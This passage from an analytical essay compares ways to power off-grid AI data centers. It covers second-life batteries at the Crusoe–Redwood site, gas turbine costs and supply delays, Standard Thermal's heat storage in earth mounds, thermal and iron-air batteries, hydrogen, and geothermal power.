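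Sources differ on the site's load and the size of its solar array, so it is unclear how generous the design was. Latitude Media's *Crusoe and Redwood Materials are powering a data center* described the site at its opening as a 1 MW proof of concept with two computing modules. At that size the batteries could run it for 63 hours, four times as long as in the 100 MW example. But the companies now count four original modules, and their expansion plans imply that those drew closer to 3 MW, which would cut the storage to about 21 hours. The companies also give the size of the system as 12 MW. Data Center Frontier's *Redwood and Crusoe Power AI with Circular Energy* takes this to be the solar capacity, while ESS News' *Second-life EV batteries get tick from US data center operator* takes it to be the power of the batteries. Twelve megawatts of flat panels would fit on the site's 20 acres, so the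 figure could be the solar capacity.

The batteries take up a surprising amount of room. Cavness (2025), in *Powering AI's future*, puts their area at about five acres, while Latitude Media puts it at about ten. At those densities, storage for the 100 MW example would cover 130 to 250 acres. New batteries in containers pack more tightly.

In March 2026 Crusoe announced that it would add 20 modules, bringing the site's demand to 20 MW. Redwood's chief executive, JB Straubel, described this as a nearly sevenfold expansion "on the same energy infrastructure". The existing array can't supply that much power. Even if panels covered all 20 acres, they would have a capacity of about 17 MW and an average output of 3.4 MW, a sixth of what the computers need. Full batteries would run the computers for about three hours. Unless the companies build a much larger array, most of the electricity will have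 to come from the grid.

Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, sees solar and batteries as a good match for smaller data centers that work alongside gigawatt campuses, Fierce Network reports. Crusoe has ordered 120 MW of iron-air batteries from Form Energy, which can run at full power for 100 hours and should begin to arrive in 2027. In the desert of southern Nevada, the battery company FFD Power is building a fully off-grid solar and battery system for a cryptocurrency miner, according to pv magazine's *Off-grid and on-site* (2026). The miner can tolerate interruptions in its power supply.

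## Gas turbines and stored heat for long dark spells

Most AI companies can't tolerate interruptions as easily as cryptocurrency miners can, so an off-grid site needs backup power for cloudy weeks and dim winters. Batteries are a poor fit because they would sit idle for most of the year.

### Why batteries suit nights but not seasons

The cost of stored electricity depends on how often the store fills and empties. At Vernon's price of $100 per kilowatt-hour and the same 10 percent annual charge as before, a battery that discharges every night costs about $27 per MWh delivered. One that fills in summer and empties in winter costs $10,000 per MWh, because it discharges only once a year. Leaving the chips idle for lack of that MWh would waste only $730.

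Covering a season also takes far more stored energy than covering a night. Vernon cites models in which a typical US location needs 1,500 MWh of storage per megawatt of steady output, enough for two months. For a 100 MW data center, batteries of that size would cost $15 billion, nearly five times as much as the data center.

Vernon's earlier essay *The Appeal of Storing Heat (in Bricks)* argues that seasonal storage has to cost less than $1 per kilowatt-hour to compete with natural gas. The table uses his prices from the two essays. Its last column excludes the cost of the energy and the turbine, and is based on converting 40–45 percent of stored heat and 40 percent of the energy in gas to electricity.

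| Store | Capital cost per kWh stored | Cost per MWh of electricity at one use a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lithium-ion battery | $100 | $10,000 |
| Hot bricks with a steam generator | $10 (heat) | $2,200–2,500 |
| Hot dirt, Standard Thermal's target | $0.10 (heat) | $22–25 |
| Natural gas in a depleted reservoir | $0.05–0.10 (fuel) | $13–25 |

### Natural gas and the wait for turbines

Gas companies already move energy between seasons by filling depleted underground reservoirs in summer and emptying them in winter. Isegoria's blog post *Natural gas is a fuel of the future* (2022) quotes Vernon's case for gas at length. He argues that gas plants are cheap because they need so little equipment. A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and spins a generator with the exhaust, so it needs no boiler, condenser or water purification. A combined-cycle plant adds a steam turbine that runs on the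 hot exhaust, which raises efficiency above 60 percent. At the time, Vernon put the cost of reservoir storage at $0.02 per kilowatt-hour and called the alternatives "awkward tweeners", too expensive to beat batteries over hours or gas over months. He now runs a company that is trying to match gas, so he has evidently changed his mind about at least one alternative.

The claim that gas plants are cheap is out of date. Energy Skeptic's *Natural Gas & Coal essential for energy storage* quotes a New York Times report that buyers without a reservation were waiting three or four years for large turbines, about twice as long as a year earlier. Building a gas plant cost two to three times as much as a few years earlier. The report appears to date from 2025, but the shortage continued in April 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported that the storage company Fluence was in talks with gas companies about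 batteries that could start data centers before their turbines arrived.

If the wait is still that long, a company that orders a large turbine in December 2026 will get it around 2030. The panels and batteries could be running by 2029, so the turbine might arrive last. The owner could open without it and accept more downtime at first, or use smaller generators if those are easier to get.

Price matters too, because a backup turbine is idle most of the time. Suppose it costs $2,000 per kilowatt, a round figure for illustration:

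1. Backup for a 100 MW site costs $200 million, or $20 million a year.
2. If it supplies 10 percent of the energy, as in the Baranko design, it produces 87,600 MWh a year. The turbine costs $228 for each of them.
3. Fuel adds about $34 per MWh, with gas at $4 per million British thermal units (Btu, the usual unit for pricing gas) and an efficiency of 40 percent.
4. The total is about $262 per MWh, roughly a third of the cost of idling the chips.

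A gas turbine is a better option than idling the data center if it runs for the equivalent of at least about 12 full days a year. A sunny desert site may not need that much backup, especially if it can pause some of its work.

Bryce (2025), in *The Era Of Super Cheap Natural Gas Is Ending*, argues that exports and AI's power demand are pushing up natural gas prices, which averaged about $2.20 per million Btu in 2024. This has little effect on the average cost of power at a site that uses its turbine only for backup. An extra dollar per million Btu adds about $8.50 to the cost of each megawatt-hour from the turbine, but only 85 cents to the average across the whole site. Price spikes are a bigger risk. Vernon notes that power plants may pay 100 times the normal price for gas during a power crunch, which is likely to come in a dark, cold winter week. Above roughly $86 per million Btu, shutting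 off the chips would be better for the owner than running the turbine. A long-term gas contract or on-site fuel tanks would reduce this risk.

A company that can get turbines may decide to run them all year. S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) concludes that an on-site combined-cycle plant outperforms solar plus batteries. The prices assumed here support that conclusion. A $2,000-per-kW plant that runs constantly at 60 percent efficiency produces electricity for about $46 per MWh before maintenance and spare capacity, compared with about $65 for the December solar design. Adding panels would still save money, since their power costs $16 per MWh and replaces $23 of gas, but running on batteries at night would cost more than burning gas. Solar and batteries therefore make most sense for companies that can't get turbines soon enough or don't want the emissions.

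ITIF (2024), a Washington think tank, argues that only gas can keep a solar- and wind-powered grid reliable, and that other seasonal storage is decades away. It proposes paying existing gas plants to stand by. An off-grid data center has no existing plant to rely on, so it has to buy one.

### How Standard Thermal stores heat in dirt

Standard Thermal's design replaces the fuel with summer sunshine. Vernon describes a mound of earth surrounded by panels, which works in five steps.

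1. **Panels.** A flat, off-grid array sends direct current straight to the mound, at a levelized cost of as little as $16 per MWh.
2. **Heaters.** Electric elements buried in the dirt turn the current into heat, like the wires in a toaster.
3. **Dirt.** Over several months the mound reaches 600 °C or more. Its outer layers insulate the core.
4. **Pipes.** A fluid flows through pipes in the mound and carries the heat out.
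5. **Steam.** A factory can use the heat directly. To get electricity, the operator makes steam and runs it through a turbine.

Mirrors could heat the dirt directly and would waste less sunlight than solar panels powering electric heaters. But panels also work under cloud, wires are simpler than a field of moving mirrors, and electric heaters easily reach high temperatures.

Vernon's arithmetic for the dirt is sound. He says a ton stores about 20 kilowatt-hours for each 100 °C of temperature change, which matches the usual heat capacity of dry soil. A 400 °C swing therefore stores 80 kilowatt-hours. Bulldozing a ton of local dirt into a mound costs about $1, so the material costs $0.0125 per kilowatt-hour, which he rounds to $0.013. Trucked sand would cost 20 to 50 times as much, and furnace-lining (refractory) bricks 500 times as much. He adds $0.05 to $0.08 per kilowatt-hour for getting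 heat in and out, which keeps the system under $0.10.

The temperature swing is harder to achieve for electricity than for factory heat. A mound that cools from 600 °C to 200 °C can still make steam for many factories, but coal plants use steam at 500–700 °C, according to Vernon's earlier essay. Either the mound has to get hotter, or the pipes have to run from cooler dirt to hotter dirt so that the cooler parts only preheat the water. If only half the swing were usable, the cost would double to $0.13–$0.19 per kilowatt-hour, which is above the company's target but far below the $1 limit.

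#### Heaters

Vernon calls the heaters the "biggest cost miracle" in the design. The resistor material costs $1 to $2 per kilowatt, but a packaged heater can cost hundreds because of its structure, insulation and controls. He wants to build them for $10 per kilowatt.

The target makes sense given the small budget for each kilowatt-hour of storage. Solar panels with a 20 percent capacity factor deliver their energy in bursts, so a mound needs 5 MW of heaters for each megawatt of steady output. At $10 per kilowatt, those heaters cost $50,000, or $0.033 per kilowatt-hour across 1,500 MWh of storage. That is around half of what Vernon budgets for moving heat in and out. At $200 per kilowatt, the heaters alone would cost $0.67 per kilowatt-hour, almost seven times the budget for the entire system.

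Cheap heaters also have to last for years inside a hot mound, where they would be hard to replace. Vernon writes that they can fail within a second when run outside their operating limits, and that ten months of destructive testing left the company with "large piles of dead heaters". The latest tests suggested that he would meet his goals for cost and reliability, but he gives no lifetimes or failure rates.

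#### Heat loss

The mound has to stay hot for months, but it leaks heat. In his essay on bricks, Vernon expected well-insulated storage for about 100 hours to lose 1 or 2 percent of its heat a day. At 1 percent a day, the mound would lose 70 percent in four months.

Building a large mound solves most of this problem. The time heat takes to cross a solid grows with the square of the distance. In typical dry soil, heat takes about three weeks to cross one meter and six years to cross ten. A large mound therefore loses heat mainly from its outer few meters, which would make up nearly all of a house-sized mound. A mound for a large data center would be big enough to keep heat loss minor.

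The same property makes it hard to get heat out quickly. Vernon's design discharges the heat over months, so it needs fewer pipes, and uses batteries for daily swings. The company went through at least half a dozen arrangements of pipes and heaters before it found one it could build cheaply.

#### Progress

Vernon's August 2025 essay describes a prototype. The company was still testing mounds at its 100-kilowatt site and planned to build its first commercial module within months. It hoped to close a funding round in early 2026 and install the first customer systems that year. Vernon expects only systems larger than a few megawatts to reach the $0.10 target, so the first customers would have paid more per kilowatt-hour. Even a year's output from the Oklahoma array would be less than a thousandth of the heat a 100 MW data center might store.

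### Turning the heat back into electricity

Vernon puts round-trip efficiency at 40 to 45 percent, so electricity bought at $16 per MWh costs $36 to $40 per MWh after storage. The mound adds $22 to $25 if it costs $0.10 per kilowatt-hour and the operator uses it once a year, for a total of $58 to $65 before the cost of the turbine.

A data center might get the electricity for free, though, because the December design in the previous section wastes about 876,000 MWh a year, half the output of its 1,000 MW of panels. Supplying a tenth of the site's electricity from stored heat would take 195,000 to 219,000 MWh, about a quarter of that surplus. The mound would cost around $20 million and contain about 2.5 million tons of dirt. At a height of 20 meters, it would cover about 30 acres, a small area compared with the solar array.

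For a 100 MW plant, the steam turbine would cost several times as much as the mound of dirt. In an earlier essay, Vernon says a new turbine would add about 40 percent to the capital cost of a seasonal heat plant. His example is a 500 MW coal plant with 120 days of heat stored in crushed granite at $0.30 to $0.50 per kilowatt-hour, which puts the turbine at roughly $700 to $1,200 per kilowatt, or $70–120 million for 100 MW. Steam turbines may cost more now, since many of the companies that make them also make gas turbines.

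Backup power is therefore still expensive even when heat storage is cheap. If the two kinds of turbine cost the same, a site that gets a tenth of its electricity from stored heat would save at most about $12 per MWh of backup power compared with burning gas, or little more than $1 per MWh averaged over all its electricity. The better reasons to store heat in dirt are that it needs no pipeline, produces no emissions and isn't exposed to fuel prices.

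#### Reusing coal plants

This is why Vernon wants to use existing turbines. Standard Thermal's first customers would buy heat, which avoids the need for a turbine and the loss from converting heat to electricity. Later, coal plants would use stored heat instead of the coal boiler to make steam and keep the rest of their equipment. The operator could also shut down the exhaust scrubbers, which are expensive to run, and start the plant faster.

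In the long run, Vernon expects heat plants to run on days when solar output is poor, supplying perhaps 10 percent of all electricity. He writes that most models predict a similar result, including one in a paper he wrote with several Stanford researchers. The paper supports his view but isn't independent evidence for it, since he co-wrote it.

Limiting a coal plant to 10 percent of its potential output also makes the land requirement manageable. A 500 MW plant that ran constantly on stored heat would need about 6 GW of panels, or around 7,000 acres packed as tightly as Vernon proposes. A plant that produced a tenth as much would need about 700 acres. A data center next door could use such a plant for backup, but only where the coal plant has enough land and a suitable campus site nearby. Most such plants already have a grid connection, so the data center's owner would have less reason to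 stay off the grid.

### Heat batteries, iron-air batteries and hydrogen

*Clean Energy Parks With Thermal Infrastructure*, a November 2026 report by Eric Gimon of the think tank Energy Innovation, reaches similar conclusions about heat. It proposes data centers that start without a connection to either the grid or a gas pipeline. New renewable plants supply the power, and thermal batteries, steam generators and backup boilers fill the gaps. The boilers are a sensible addition because they can make steam for the same turbine if the stored heat runs out, so the owner doesn't need to size the thermal storage for the worst week in decades.

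The report supports Vernon's general idea more than his particular product. Commercial thermal batteries are mostly insulated modules that store heat for hours or days, and Vernon thinks they will lose to lithium-ion batteries because the two compete to provide daily storage. In that argument, he doesn't consider that a data center could use them to cover a handful of dark days. At his estimate of $10 per kilowatt-hour for bricks and a steam generator, which again excludes the turbine, the storage costs less than idling the chips if it fills and empties at least three or four times a year, compared with 14 times for an ordinary battery.

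Nobody has yet shown this working at a large data center. Latitude Media reports that three companies, Antora, Rondo and Tempo, are seeking data center customers but had not announced any major partnerships with them. Antora's best evidence is the 5,000 MWh system it built in under a year at a biofuel plant in South Dakota. If that figure refers to heat, the system could power a 100 MW data center for less than a day. Tempo plans to demonstrate power generation in San Diego in early 2027. Its chief executive also suggests using the turbine's exhaust heat to drive chillers, which would turn some of the lost energy into cooling. Antora and Tempo both say they can undercut the alternatives, but neither would give a price. Gimon's slides for the National Academies cite a precedent for off-grid heat storage, a Rondo battery at Holmes Western Oil in California.

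Iron-air batteries need no turbine, because they return electricity directly. In his essay on bricks, Vernon rated them as more expensive than hot bricks and much slower to recharge, but slightly more efficient. Their supply is also tight. Heatmap reports that Form Energy will begin deliveries to a Google data center in 2028 and expects its factory to make 500 MW a year by the end of that year. Backup for one 1 GW campus would take two years of that output.

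Hydrogen also avoids the turbine if the owner uses fuel cells. In the design from *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen*, surplus solar power splits water, salt caverns hold the hydrogen until winter, and the site turns it back into electricity. The study's $1.1 billion annual saving is relative to using batteries alone, which are so bad at seasonal storage that almost any workable alternative would save a lot, so it doesn't show that hydrogen would cost less than gas or hot dirt.

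Vernon is skeptical of hydrogen. In the passages Isegoria quotes, he says it makes pipeline metal brittle and holds a third as much energy as natural gas in the same volume, so it would need new and larger infrastructure. But he also predicts that any widespread hydrogen storage will be local and will serve industry and electricity. An off-grid data center above a salt cavern fits that description quite well. The main limitation is that developers can only build where there is suitable salt.

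### Nuclear and geothermal power

Steady power plants would remove most of the need for storage, but Vernon doesn't expect them to be cheap and widely available soon. He explains in *What Would You Do?*, an October 2025 essay on nuclear regulation, that a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down and that a nuclear plant employs about 20 times as many people as a gas plant of the same size. He considers two reforms in the essay, a private regulator owned by the plant operators and a system of mandatory insurance with buffer zones around reactors, but doesn't discuss data centers. He is more hopeful about enhanced geothermal, which involves fracturing hot rock between two wells and pumping water through it. Vernon (2026), in *Updating on Geothermal's 2025 Progress (in 2026)*, writes that it suits data centers because they can be built near the heat, though most of the logical sites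 are in the Intermountain West and the economics remain unproven. The leading company, Fervo, expected its Cape Station plant in Utah to produce its first power in the last quarter of 2026. S&P Global gives a capital cost of $7,000 per kilowatt for the first phase and $5,500 for the second. At the lower price, 100 MW would cost $550 million, which is within the range of the winter solar designs, and the plant wouldn't need storage to run at night. According to JPT's *Geothermal energy*, Google has agreed to buy 396 MW from Cape Station, expected in 2028, as part of the supply for a planned Utah data center.
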